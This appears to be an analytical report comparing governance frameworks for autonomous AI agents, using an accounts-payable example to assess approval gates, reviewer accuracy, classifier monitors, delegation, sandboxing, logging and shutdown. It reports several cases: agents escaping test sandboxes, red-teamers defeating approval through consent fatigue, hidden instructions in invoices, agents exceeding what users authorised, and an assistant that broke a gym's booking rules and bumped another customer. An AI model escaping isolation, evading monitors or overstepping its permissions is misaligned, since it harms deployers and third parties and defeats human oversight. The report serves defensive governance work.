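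Feng and colleagues had made a similar distinction in June 2025, using the word "agency" for an agent's capacity to act. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

IMDA counts human involvement as part of autonomy, so adding an approval gate makes an agent less autonomous. The Forum's 2025 paper instead treats oversight as a safeguard that should increase with autonomy and authority. The Forum's approach is easier to use for choosing safeguards, because a company can't use an autonomy level that already includes the approval gate to decide whether it needs one.

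The May playbook also broadens authority beyond tools and permissions to include the power to represent the organisation and, where the organisation explicitly grants it, to make binding commitments. An agent that can only send email has a small action-space in the technical sense, but an email accepting a supplier's new prices could still commit the company to paying them.

The Agentic Trust Framework raises authority and autonomy together at each promotion, so it doesn't fit agents that have a lot of autonomy but little authority. For example, an agent might check old invoices for duplicates overnight, with nobody watching and no power to change anything. It would have an Intern's permissions, but its freedom from supervision would be closer to a Principal's. This agent fits IMDA's scheme more easily, because a company can choose the observer level and still give the agent read-only access.

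### Three actions, graded

The table applies each scheme's criteria to three of the accounts-payable agent's actions, including a $4,000 payment to a supplier already on file. The issuers haven't graded these actions themselves.

| Scheme | Post a ledger entry | Pay a $4,000 invoice | Change bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA, human collaborates | A person approves | A person approves | A person approves |
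| IMDA, human approves | Agent acts alone | A person approves if the amount is above the company's limit | A person approves if the company counts the action as critical |
| Dayos's tiers | Tier 1: agent acts once the user confirms | Tier 2: a specialist approves | Tier 3: agent may not do it |
| Microsoft | Agent acts alone | A person approves | A person approves a separate request, perhaps with a second approver |
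| Agentic Trust Framework, Junior | A person approves | A person approves | A person approves |
| Agentic Trust Framework, Senior | Agent acts and notifies | Agent acts and notifies, if within its limit | Agent acts and notifies, if the company has approved this type of action |
| Agentic Trust Framework, Principal | Agent acts alone | Agent acts alone | Agent acts alone |
| World Economic Forum playbook | Permitted | Conditional | Conditional or prohibited |

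The schemes differ most on the bank details. Dayos's criteria bar the agent from them altogether, while under the Agentic Trust Framework a Principal agent could change them without asking if they fell within its approved area of work. Microsoft's criteria would let a new agent post ledger entries on its first day. Under the Agentic Trust Framework, it could post none for two weeks, and a person would then have to approve about 900 over the next four weeks. Grading by record is therefore stricter than grading by consequence for harmless actions by new agents, but looser for dangerous actions by experienced ones.

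Whether the agent can make the $4,000 payment without approval depends mostly on the limit that the company sets. With a limit of $5,000, the agent pays the invoice alone under IMDA's third level, but with a limit of $2,000, a clerk has to approve it. The playbook also allows a fixed rule, instead of a person, to serve as the checkpoint for a conditional action. For example, the payment system could release the $4,000 only if the invoice matched a purchase order.

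Dayos's first tier relies on the user to confirm the agent's proposal. This works for a password reset because the employee who asked for it knows whether the proposal is right. In accounts payable, the request comes from the supplier, and a fraudulent supplier would confirm the proposal even if it were wrong. The company would need to have a clerk confirm the proposal instead, or replace the confirmation with an automatic check.

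A change of bank details may lead to payments that can't be reversed, even though anyone with access can restore the old number. IMDA similarly warns that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers later obligations, such as a contract or a sale. A company that looked only at the database field would put the change in the wrong tier.

### A spotless record and an irreversible action

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has spent a year proposing changes of bank details for a clerk to approve. All 240 proposals were correct, and the company is considering letting it make the next change without approval. Under the Agentic Trust Framework, the agent's record counts towards a promotion that could allow this. Under Microsoft's criteria, the record doesn't matter, because the next change could do as much damage as the first. Dayos would also refuse. It says it will reconsider some tier 3 actions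 as safeguards improve and are shown to work in practice, but its examples are real-time detection of unusual behaviour and agents that verify each other's work, not a long run of successes by one agent.

The best argument for earned autonomy is based on expected loss. If a false account number costs the company $40,000 on average, and the agent gets one change in 10,000 wrong, the expected loss is $4 a change. If a clerk who earns $30 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each change, the check costs $7.50, which is more than it saves even if the clerk never makes a mistake. Under a limit based on consequence alone, the company would keep the check forever, and an agent that had passed thousands of tests would face the same limit as an untested one. Feng and colleagues add that human involvement can make the result worse when the information is too complex for the person to follow.

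A scheme based on an agent's track record can also take autonomy away. If suppliers change their invoice layouts and the agent starts misreading amounts, a scheme based only on consequences would leave its autonomy unchanged, because the consequences of a ledger entry are the same as before. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* describes demotion gates as well as promotion gates for every level. The World Economic Forum's 2025 paper compares agents to human users, who earn permissions by performing well over time, as when a new clerk is eventually trusted to change bank details.

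The first argument for setting limits by consequence alone is that an agent's record proves little. At 20 changes a month, an agent that gets 1% of them wrong has about a 9% chance (0.99^240) of getting through a year without an error. After such a year, it would still enter a false account number about every five months on average. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 10,000, as the expected-loss argument assumes, the company would need about 30,000 correct changes in a row, which would take 125 years. A record builds up much faster for ledger entries than for the rare actions where a mistake does the most harm.

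These figures also hold only if future requests resemble past ones. A thief has an incentive to send a different kind, and can wait until the agent no longer needs approval before sending a hostile invoice.

The comparison with a human employee is weak here too. A clerk who diverts payments risks dismissal and prosecution, but the playbook concedes that agents have no clear legal status, moral responsibility or concern for their reputation, and says governance has to make up for this. It also says that many agents in one company may run on the same model, so one weakness could affect them all. Clean records from 50 of those agents therefore provide far fewer than 50 independent pieces of evidence.

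Supporters of earned autonomy can reply that a company needn't wait 125 years, because it can run 30,000 simulated changes in a test environment. This would greatly improve the evidence about ordinary mistakes but help less with attacks, since the tests would include only the tricks the testers had thought of. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the worst outcome is likely to come from a random error, which testing can measure, or from an attacker exploiting a weakness the tests missed. The case for a fixed limit is stronger for changing bank details, which attracts thieves, than for permanently deleting duplicate files, which is also irreversible but offers an attacker much less.

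The published schemes are less extreme than either argument. The Agentic Trust Framework still limits what a promoted agent can do. The playbook takes an "earned approach" to expanding authority but recommends stricter limits for irreversible actions. That combination seems right for accounts payable. An action's consequences would limit how much freedom any agent could have in taking it, and a particular agent's record would determine how much freedom it got within that limit.

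A company that wants to raise the limit on bank details can make the action less dangerous instead of waiting for a longer track record. For example, the payment system could hold all payments to a new account number for ten days while the company writes to the supplier at its old address. The company could then catch many false changes before any money left, so it would have a better reason to let the agent change bank details.

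### Thresholds, reviews and combined levels

None of these schemes gives a method for turning a risk assessment into a number. IMDA leaves payment limits to the company, and under the playbook, each organisation derives its thresholds from its own risk tiers. The Agentic Trust Framework's percentages and minimum periods measure an agent's record, not the risk of an action. Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy by running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding user involvement in each round until it reaches a required success rate. The least involvement needed to reach that rate determines the agent's level. They do not specify the rate, so the same agent could be level 5 if the required rate is 90% and level 4 if it is 99%.

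The schemes also differ in who assigns the level. Under the playbook, the owner of the deployment and a separate risk owner must both approve the agent's initial authority. Organisations should also decide in advance how to settle any later disagreement between the risk owner and whoever runs the agent from day to day. The Agentic Trust Framework adds approvers at its higher levels.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside government body, non-profit or company test the agent and issue an "autonomy certificate" that sets the highest level at which it may operate. The developer would first submit evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. This would stop a manager from raising an agent's autonomy level to save staff time, but the certifier wouldn't necessarily know how much damage a wrong bank account could do in a particular company.

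The certificate would cover only one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it when any of these changed. The playbook similarly requires a new authorisation after events such as an incident, a new tool or a change in the agent's scope. It also requires scheduled reviews but leaves their frequency to the organisation.

The rules are least developed for agents that work together. The playbook authorises such a group as a single system, because agents that each follow the rules can still break them collectively. When one agent acts at another's request, the playbook also limits it to the permissions both agents have. This prevents an agent from gaining power by asking a more privileged one for help. But if the company splits accounts payable between an agent that only reads invoices and one that pays them, the two share no payment permission,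 so the rule, taken literally, would block every payment the reading agent requested. The company would have to let a fixed workflow start the paying agent instead.

That rule combines permissions, not autonomy levels, so the playbook has no formula for grading the pair if a clerk approves everything the paying agent does but nobody checks the reading agent. Feng and colleagues discuss only which mixtures of levels are likely to work. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it. For accounts payable, the cautious choice is to grade the pair by the less supervised agent, because a clerk who sees only the amount the reading agent passed on can't tell whether it matches the invoice.

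## When a human must approve, and whether approval works

Most of the grading schemes still have a person approve changes to bank details, and often larger payments. The frameworks largely agree on which kinds of action need human approval, but they offer little evidence on how often reviewers catch mistakes. Several studies from 2026 suggest that reviewers miss many.

### What triggers an approval request

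Three of the documents list circumstances in which a company should make an agent wait.

| Trigger | IMDA | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | Yes, including deletions, messages and payments | Yes, if the action is difficult to reverse | Yes, with stricter approval for actions that are harder to reverse |
| High stakes | Yes, such as final decisions in healthcare or law | Yes, such as system resets | Yes, judged by blast radius |
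| Sensitive data | Yes, for editing it | Partly: deleting critical records or logs, and sending data out of the network | Not a separate trigger |
| Unusual behaviour | Yes, such as opening a database outside the agent's work | Yes: the agent stops and escalates when a situation is uncertain | Not a trigger, but the company watches for unusual patterns of requests |
| Value above a limit | Yes, and users may set the limit | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

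Under the Agentic Trust Framework, whether a human must approve an action depends mainly on the agent's level, while under the World Economic Forum's playbook it depends on whether the company has classed the action as conditional.

All three lists in the table would require approval for a change of bank details. Whether ordinary payments need approval is less clear. IMDA counts every payment as irreversible. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners don't mention payments in their advice on approval, but they include "network egress", meaning data that leaves the organisation's network. Read literally, that covers every payment instruction the agent sends to the bank and every email it sends to a supplier. Microsoft leaves the company to judge how reversible and damaging a payment is.

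The agencies' advice on uncertain situations is also hard to reconcile with their rule that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary. While the agent is working, it will often be the one that has to recognise that a situation is uncertain. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, gives some evidence that agents can do this. It reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent that has followed a hidden instruction in an invoice may not be uncertain, so the agencies' advice helps more with mistakes than with attacks.

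### What the reviewer sees and what holds the action

The documents differ more on what an approval request should look like. IMDA wants the request to be short and to make the risk clear, perhaps with a confidence score. Microsoft wants the system to write the request from the tool call, not from the agent's description. The six agencies give no advice on wording.

IMDA's and Microsoft's advice can conflict. In IMDA's case study of Tencent's CodeBuddy, the coding agent proposes a long command that backs up a database, and the developer sees a plain-language explanation that begins "I'm going to create a full backup" and ends with an assurance that the operation is read-only. The explanation is much easier to understand than the command, but if the agent writes it, the developer is relying on the agent's own account of what it will do.

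A confidence score has a similar problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes anchoring bias, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An approval request nearly always shows the agent's decision first, and a score of 98% makes it harder to disagree. For bank details, the company could avoid this by hiding the agent's proposed account number. The clerk would phone the supplier and type in the number the supplier gave, and the system would compare the two numbers.

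All three documents say, at least in principle, that the agent should not decide when to ask for approval, but they differ on how firmly the system should enforce this. The rule from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would allow a designer to write the approval requirement into the agent's prompt. IMDA prefers enforcement at the system level where possible, and Microsoft wants the same kind of action to trigger a request every time. The Directorate and its partners also say organisations should regularly test whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including human approval, which would expose an approval requirement that existed only in the prompt.

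### The approval load in accounts payable

If a clerk approves all 2,020 changes that the accounts-payable agent makes each month, the clerk handles around 96 requests every working day. At two minutes each, the approvals take about 67 hours a month.

Suppose the clerk approves only the 80 monthly payments above $5,000 and the 20 monthly changes of bank details. That is roughly five requests a day, and at two minutes each they take about 3.3 hours a month. But two minutes is too short to telephone a supplier. If each change of bank details takes 15 minutes, the total rises to about 7.7 hours, which is still a small fraction of the original load.

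The saving comes from leaving 920 payments unreviewed. If a thief sends ten forged invoices for $4,900 each, all ten fall below the limit and the company loses $49,000. A single forged invoice for $49,000 would have reached the clerk. Lowering the limit to $4,000 wouldn't prevent this, because the thief could send more invoices for smaller amounts.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this type of problem, in which an agent's actions are individually allowed but add up to something the company would have refused. It proposes designing approval around consequences. In accounts payable, for example, the limit could apply to the total sent to each bank account over 30 days. The second payment of $4,900 would bring the total to $9,800, so the clerk would see it. The clerk would also have more payments to review, because some honest suppliers send several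 invoices a month. If 60 more payments needed approval, they would take the clerk another two hours.

A thief who controls ten accounts could get around a running total by sending one payment to each, so the company also needs a check that doesn't depend on the amount, such as matching every invoice to a purchase order.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

Automation bias was a concern long before AI agents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research in settings such as aviation found that people overlook problems an automated system fails to flag and act on its wrong advice. There is evidence of the same bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for their decisions, so a result from one setting may not apply to another.

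In accounts payable, the clerk could make either kind of error. If the agent doesn't mark an invoice as suspicious, the clerk may not look for signs of forgery. If the agent recommends a new account number, the clerk may accept it despite an odd email address.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking the work of a computer-use agent. Participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result when they used a display that listed the agent's steps and summarised them along the way. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The tasks involved answering questions, so the result may not apply to approving payments, but it suggests that a company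 shouldn't judge a new approval screen by whether reviewers like it or feel confident using it.

Reviewers did somewhat better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a preregistered experiment (the researchers fixed their main analysis in advance). The agent sometimes tried to do more than its task required. Participants in the human-approval group stopped about 60% of the 238 overreaching actions that appeared in permission prompts and approved the other 96 (40.3%).

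Another group wrote its own permission policies, and approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that reached a prompt. The two percentages aren't a fair comparison, because this group's prompts showed only the actions that its policies had sent for approval. But in the initial sample of 94 people, the policy group also blocked 25 percentage points less overreach overall than the human-approval group. Only 16 people in that sample wrote policies, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result is a reason for caution about IMDA's suggestion that users set some of their own limits. A company could let clerks lower the payment limit but not raise it.

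The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know what the study measured.

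Human reviewers caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate AI model (a classifier) checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a person had approved. People caught six that the classifier had let through. Together they would have caught 943, which is about half a percentage point more than the classifier caught alone.

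The testers also did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits Microsoft's account of red-teamers who got past approval partly by exploiting consent fatigue, since an attacker could send harmless requests first and the harmful one later. But some of the drop may have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

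These figures probably understate what a careful employee would catch. The testers weren't working on their own code, and they faced no consequences for approving a bad command. Anthropic was also justifying its decision to replace most approval prompts with the classifier. Even so, 13.6% is so low that a company would need its own evidence before assuming its clerks do much better on routine requests.

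### What users of deployed agents do

Records of real use show a similar pattern, though they don't show directly how many mistakes people missed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. Approval rates would also be high if most requests were safe, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. IMDA's proposed override rate has the same weakness. The planted commands are better evidence because every approval of one was a mistake.

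Many users turn off approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. A company that relies on approval therefore has to stop its employees from turning it off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, often to avoid answering hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. Some reports involved both problems. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often approval prevents them.

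One of its examples also shows a limit to Microsoft's advice on wording. A user may see a request to run `python3 setup.py`, a common way to install software. The request shows the exact tool call, but the user can't tell what the script will do without opening it. A payment request is easier to present accurately because the supplier, amount and account number are all in the call.

A more favourable reading is that experienced users supervise differently. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they monitor the work and step in when necessary.

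Some of those interruptions may have had little to do with safety. People commonly interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interrupting also works better for code than for payments. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but a clerk who interrupts the agent just after it pays a thief is too late to stop the payment.

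The same research examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public interface. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see every customer's full system. If the 0.8% is roughly right, most companies could require human approval for every irreversible action without overloading the people who approve them. Accounts payable is an exception, because about half of the agent's 2,020 writes are payments or changes that lead to payments.

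### A few gates, backed by structural limits

These findings are arguably evidence only against asking for approval constantly. People who answer 96 requests a day may stop reading them, but the same people might take five a day seriously, especially if they understand each decision.

Some evidence supports making fewer approval requests. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and require a judgement about the work as a whole. However, users may reject more plans simply because they have opinions about them, not because they spot more dangerous ones. The testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, which favours fewer requests. But they caught only about 17% even early in a session, so reducing the number of requests wouldn't be enough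 by itself.

Anthropic argues for less manual approval, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In its earlier post, it accepted that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. The recommendation is not a measurement of how well such review works. None of these studies tested a reviewer who checks the request against an independent source, as the clerk does by telephoning the supplier on a number already on file. That check should work better than reading a prompt because it brings in information an attacker doesn't control.

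Structural limits have a stronger case because they reduce the loss whether or not the reviewer is paying attention. Suppose a false account number costs the company $40,000 on average. If the clerk catches 13.6% of false changes, like Anthropic's testers, the expected loss from each attempt is about $34,600. If the clerk catches 60%, as in the permission-policy experiment, it falls to about $16,000. But if the payment system sends no more than $5,000 to any new account in its first 30 days, the expected loss is at most about $4,300 even with the worse clerk, because the real supplier will probably have complained about not being paid by the time the limit ends. The limit reduces the expected loss more than the better clerk does, although it also delays large payments to suppliers who have genuinely changed banks.

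An automated reviewer could cover some of the actions that no longer reach a person. Anthropic designed its classifier to receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. This excludes the agent's explanations, which might sway the classifier toward approval, and the documents the agent has read, which might contain hidden instructions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's employees. At that rate, it would wrongly hold about eight of the 1,920 unreviewed writes in accounts payable each month.

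The classifier isn't a complete substitute, however. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user authorised. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A classifier without access to the invoice also couldn't detect that it was forged, because paying suppliers is what the company told the agent to do.

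### What the frameworks leave open

IMDA says reviewers need training and enough expertise to judge the agent's work, but it doesn't say how a company should test either. In one of its case studies, the recruitment-software company X0PA teaches users that its agents can misread unusual career paths and may be less reliable when there is little data on a candidate. A clerk who checks invoices would need similar training on forged ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors, but that doesn't determine who is qualified to approve an agent's work.

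The reviewer may also have a conflict of interest. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that discussions of oversight overlook how much the user must do at once: complete the task, judge whether each step is safe and foresee the consequences. If the company measures a clerk by how many invoices go out on time, time spent on careful checks counts against the clerk. The company could assign approvals to someone without that target, but the frameworks don't require it.

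They don't set a maximum workload either, so the company would have to find its own limit by tracking how its clerks' accuracy changes over a day. Anthropic's figure of 50 prompts isn't a safe limit to use, because detection was already poor before that point and checking an account number differs from reading a command.

IMDA recommends denying the action if supervisors are unreachable, but it doesn't specify how long to wait, who should deputise or what happens to the rest of the agent's work. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and if it is running without a user to ask, it shuts down. For accounts payable, stopping completely might be excessive, as the agent could still match invoices while payments wait. After a week's absence, a clerk who has to approve every action would return to about 480 requests and be strongly tempted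 to approve them together, while one who approves only the selected actions would have about 24.

No framework gives an acceptable rate of missed errors. The Agentic Trust Framework's percentages apply to the agent, not the reviewer, and IMDA's override rates and response times show only that a reviewer may be careless. A company could measure the rate by planting fake requests to change bank details among the real ones, with a safeguard so that approving a fake has no effect. If the clerk caught 20 out of 20, the company could be 95% confident that the clerk catches at least 86% of similar fakes. To be equally confident that the clerk catches at least 95%, the company would need to see 59 caught in a row, which would take about a year if it planted five a month. It would still have to decide whether missing one in 20 is tolerable, which depends on how much money a single change can divert.

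## Access, isolation, delegation and shutdown: differences and omissions

Reviewers miss many dangerous requests, so controls that work without anyone watching are important. In the table, "detailed" means the issuer explains how a control should work, and "mentioned" means it only names the control or gives a brief instruction. A dash means the entry is unconfirmed for the current edition. The table omits Singapore's security addendum and GovTech's framework because all their entries would be dashes. NIST's row covers its draft paper on agent identity because its overlays for agents have no draft yet.

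| Document | Identity | Isolation | Delegation | Outside tools | Logging | Shutdown | Rollback | Reporting incidents to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six cyber agencies | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| IMDA | Detailed | Mentioned | Mentioned | Detailed | Detailed | Mentioned | Absent | Absent |
| Microsoft | Detailed | Mentioned | Mentioned | Detailed | Mentioned | – | – | – |
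| Agentic Trust Framework | Mentioned | Mentioned | – | – | Mentioned | Detailed | Mentioned | – |
| MAESTRO version 2 | Mentioned | – | – | – | Mentioned | – | – | – |
| NIST identity paper | Mentioned | – | Mentioned | – | Mentioned | – | – | – |

The advice is most detailed on what an agent may access and least detailed on what to do after it has caused damage. IMDA leaves most technical controls to other documents, but it also omits advice on reporting incidents to outsiders. That omission matters because IMDA is writing for managers, whose job includes deciding whom to tell.

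### Proving which agent is acting

IMDA wants every agent to have a cryptographically verifiable identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter and want agents to use mutual TLS certificates for every call to another agent or a service, and to give fresh cryptographic proof before each privileged call.

Microsoft is less consistent about when an agent needs a cryptographic identity. Its list of mitigations calls for one in "high-risk scenarios", but its list of actions for the coming quarter drops that condition. An agent that only checks old invoices for duplicates could probably do without one under the first list but would need one under the second.

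The difference probably comes from what each issuer is worried about. Microsoft's advice is mainly about one agent deceiving another, which can't happen to an agent that works alone. IMDA wants every agent, even a harmless one, to be traceable to a responsible person or department. The six agencies also consider attackers who steal keys or alter instructions. They recommend signing authorised commands and checking that nobody has changed an agent's task or constraints. In accounts payable, the finance manager could sign the rule that the agent pays only suppliers on file, and the harness could refuse to start if the text had changed. This would detect tampering with the rule, but it wouldn't make the model follow it.

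### Passing authority down a chain of agents

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has a backlog of 100 invoices and starts a helper agent to pay half of them. The frameworks differ on where the helper's authority should come from.

IMDA recommends that an agent's authorisations generally be non-transferable, so an agent helping another would need its own permission from the company's central system. The six agencies allow one agent to delegate to another but want an expiry time and a record of the chain. The World Economic Forum's playbook limits an agent acting at another's request to the permissions both hold, while NIST is considering tokens whose permissions shrink at each step. Microsoft focuses on verifying the helping agent's identity.

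The agencies tell organisations to prohibit "unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". Read literally, this wording lets an agent delegate without approval as long as it sets a timer and keeps a record. The agencies probably mean that delegation needs approval, a timer and a record, since the same sentence prohibits agents from changing their own privileges. A company should write the stricter version into its policy.

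The agencies' trusted registry also makes short-lived helpers difficult to manage. If a helper exists for only 40 seconds, the company would have to register it as soon as it starts, and a weekly comparison of the registry with the running agents would miss it. If the accounts-payable agent could register helpers itself, an attacker who hijacked it could create as many as they liked. A separate service should therefore create the helpers and limit their number.

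Narrowing each helper's permissions doesn't limit what the helpers can do together. Ten helpers that can each spend £2,000 can spend £20,000 between them, so the payment system also needs a limit for the whole job.

IMDA's stricter default suits organisations that must name someone accountable for each agent. The agencies also write for developers whose agents routinely hand work to one another, and those developers would find it hard to follow a general ban on transferring authority.

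### Who answers for an outside agent

The six agencies and Microsoft mostly tell companies to inspect what they install. The agencies describe tool squatting, in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's. They also warn that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. Given two tools for looking up tax numbers, an agent might prefer the one described as the fastest and most trusted. The agencies therefore recommend a standard format for tool descriptions, without persuasive language.

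IMDA gives more attention to the relationship with the supplier. A company may not be able to tell what information a vendor's agent relies on, what it infers from conversations or how it stores data. IMDA recommends that deployers ask vendors to disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data, in addition to getting contract terms and control features. It also suggests using the MCP connection as a checkpoint that filters sensitive data, logs every exchange and admits only trusted servers. A small company could run such a checkpoint without much help from the vendor, but the checkpoint wouldn't cover tools that connect some other way.

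IMDA holds the deployer accountable for an outside agent too. The agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, but a company's internal policy doesn't bind its vendor. Neither IMDA nor the agencies explain how the company and vendor should share a loss. Dividing a loss is even harder when a supplier's own billing agent deals with the accounts-payable agent, because the company's contract with the supplier may cover the goods but not the software that sends the bill.

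An agent can harm a business that didn't deploy it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed to an ABC News report as an example of the unintended behaviour its guidance warns about. According to the report, an AI assistant changed an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change.

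That guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, not for a gym whose customer uses one. The gym's best protection would be a booking system that enforces its own rules, whether a person or an agent makes the booking. The accounts-payable company needs the same protection if suppliers' agents can log in to its supplier portal.

### Isolation, and whether anyone tests it

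In 2026, several AI agents escaped test environments that were supposed to be isolated. A company that sandboxes its agent therefore needs evidence that the sandbox works.

The six agencies come closest to asking for that evidence. They recommend regularly assessing an agent's ability to bypass safeguards, including "communication barriers", and using the results to check existing controls. IMDA recommends testing before deployment to gain confidence that controls work, and in its OpenClaw example it tells organisations to attempt forbidden actions. In its announcement, Microsoft asks for tests of whole attack chains but doesn't single out isolation.

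Testing whether the system blocks a forbidden action can give a different result from testing whether the agent can escape. If a tester asks the accounts-payable agent to open the payroll and the system refuses, the first test is passed. The agent might still be able to reach the payroll through a shared backup server, but the tester would discover this only by letting a capable agent look for a way around the refusal. The escape test, which is the agencies' version, is therefore the better test of isolation. The company needs to repeat it when it changes the model, because a stronger model may find a route that the old one missed.

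One of IMDA's case studies shows how to test a boundary thoroughly. The property company City Developments Limited wanted to know whether users of its internal agent system, which answers business questions, could get information they weren't allowed to see. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested all 28 combinations of seven user accounts and four areas of data. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and gradually steered conversations towards forbidden subjects, such as a property user asking about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue.

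The testers then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. This comparison is useful because an agent can refuse a question and still reveal part of the answer. They also gave the system partly correct versions of its own instructions to see whether it would complete them. IMDA's account doesn't include the results.

Another case study shows how a company's own agents can weaken isolation. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents with access to as much company information as possible. It gave Howard, an agent that answers outsiders' questions, a separate memory, but the internal agents choose what goes into it. Employees vet outsiders' messages before Howard reads them.

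If an internal agent misjudges a document, a trade secret could enter Howard's memory without anyone breaching a barrier. A fixed list of approved documents would be safer. The company expects to stop vetting messages by hand as Howard improves, which would make the contents of the memory matter even more. The company's approach to internal access is also hard to reconcile with the principle of least privilege, which IMDA recommends in the same framework.

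GovTech's experience suggests why companies accept weaker isolation. Its developers originally connected to approved MCP servers from containers on their own machines. To make adoption easier, GovTech stopped requiring these complicated containers. It now relies on sandboxes built into the coding tools and a gateway managed by the internet company Cloudflare, where these are available. Developers are more likely to use a control that doesn't slow them down, but the vendor of a coding tool now supplies both the agent and its sandbox. GovTech tested its guardrails against external threats, and this arrangement also calls for tests in which the agent itself tries to escape the sandbox.

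### Logs

IMDA and the six agencies both want to protect logs, but IMDA recommends making it impossible to delete records of an agent's failures, whereas the agencies allow a deletion once a human approves it. The agencies' rule permits legitimate deletions, such as removing a supplier's personal data when the law requires it, but a dishonest manager could also approve the removal of evidence. A company could avoid much of the conflict between the two rules by keeping only a reference to personal data in the permanent record.

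The payroll system at Terminal 3, the data-privacy company in another of IMDA's case studies, logs blocked actions as well as completed ones. This is worth copying. If the accounts-payable agent tries to change a supplier's bank details 15 times in an hour and the harness refuses each time, a reviewer can see from the log that something is wrong even though the supplier database hasn't changed.

However, good logs take a lot of work. In its response to the draft of Singapore's security addendum, CrowdStrike (2025) pointed out that taint tracing and continuous monitoring depend on "rich, timely and well-governed telemetry", meaning the records that systems produce as they run. It asked the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore to recognise a unified data layer, which brings records from laptops, cloud services and applications into one place. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in that recommendation,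 but its criticism is fair, because a company can't follow untrusted data through systems that keep no records.

### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

The Agentic Trust Framework is the most specific on shutdown, with its one-second kill switch. IMDA asks for a way to take agents offline but sets no time limit. The six agencies recommend live interruption, automatic pauses after unusual behaviour and limits that cut off long-running tasks, but not a dedicated kill switch.

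Two companies in IMDA's case studies built automatic stops. Cyber Sierra's agent for security questionnaires sends each answer through two automated reviews, and the system ends the attempt if the answer hasn't passed both within three rounds. The payments company Ant International ends a workflow after a set number of failed checks. These stops work well when an agent's results are visibly poor, but they might not stop an agent from paying a forged invoice, because the payment could pass every check.

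Stopping the agent can also leave work unfinished. If a supervisor halts the accounts-payable agent after 30 of 50 payments, someone has to find out which 30 went through before restarting it, or the company may pay those suppliers twice. IMDA and the six agencies don't explain how to handle this. The payment system could give each payment a unique reference and reject any repeat.

The word "rollback" can also mislead. The six agencies recommend rollback mechanisms that return a system to "known-good agent behaviours", such as an earlier version of its prompt or model, but this doesn't restore anything the agent has deleted. They separately ask for actions to be reversible after a task, without saying how. Neither they nor IMDA tell organisations to keep backups that the agent can't reach. This may be because backups are already a standard part of security, and the agencies want companies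 to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. The omission is still significant because an agent can delete a database.

### The Replit database deletion

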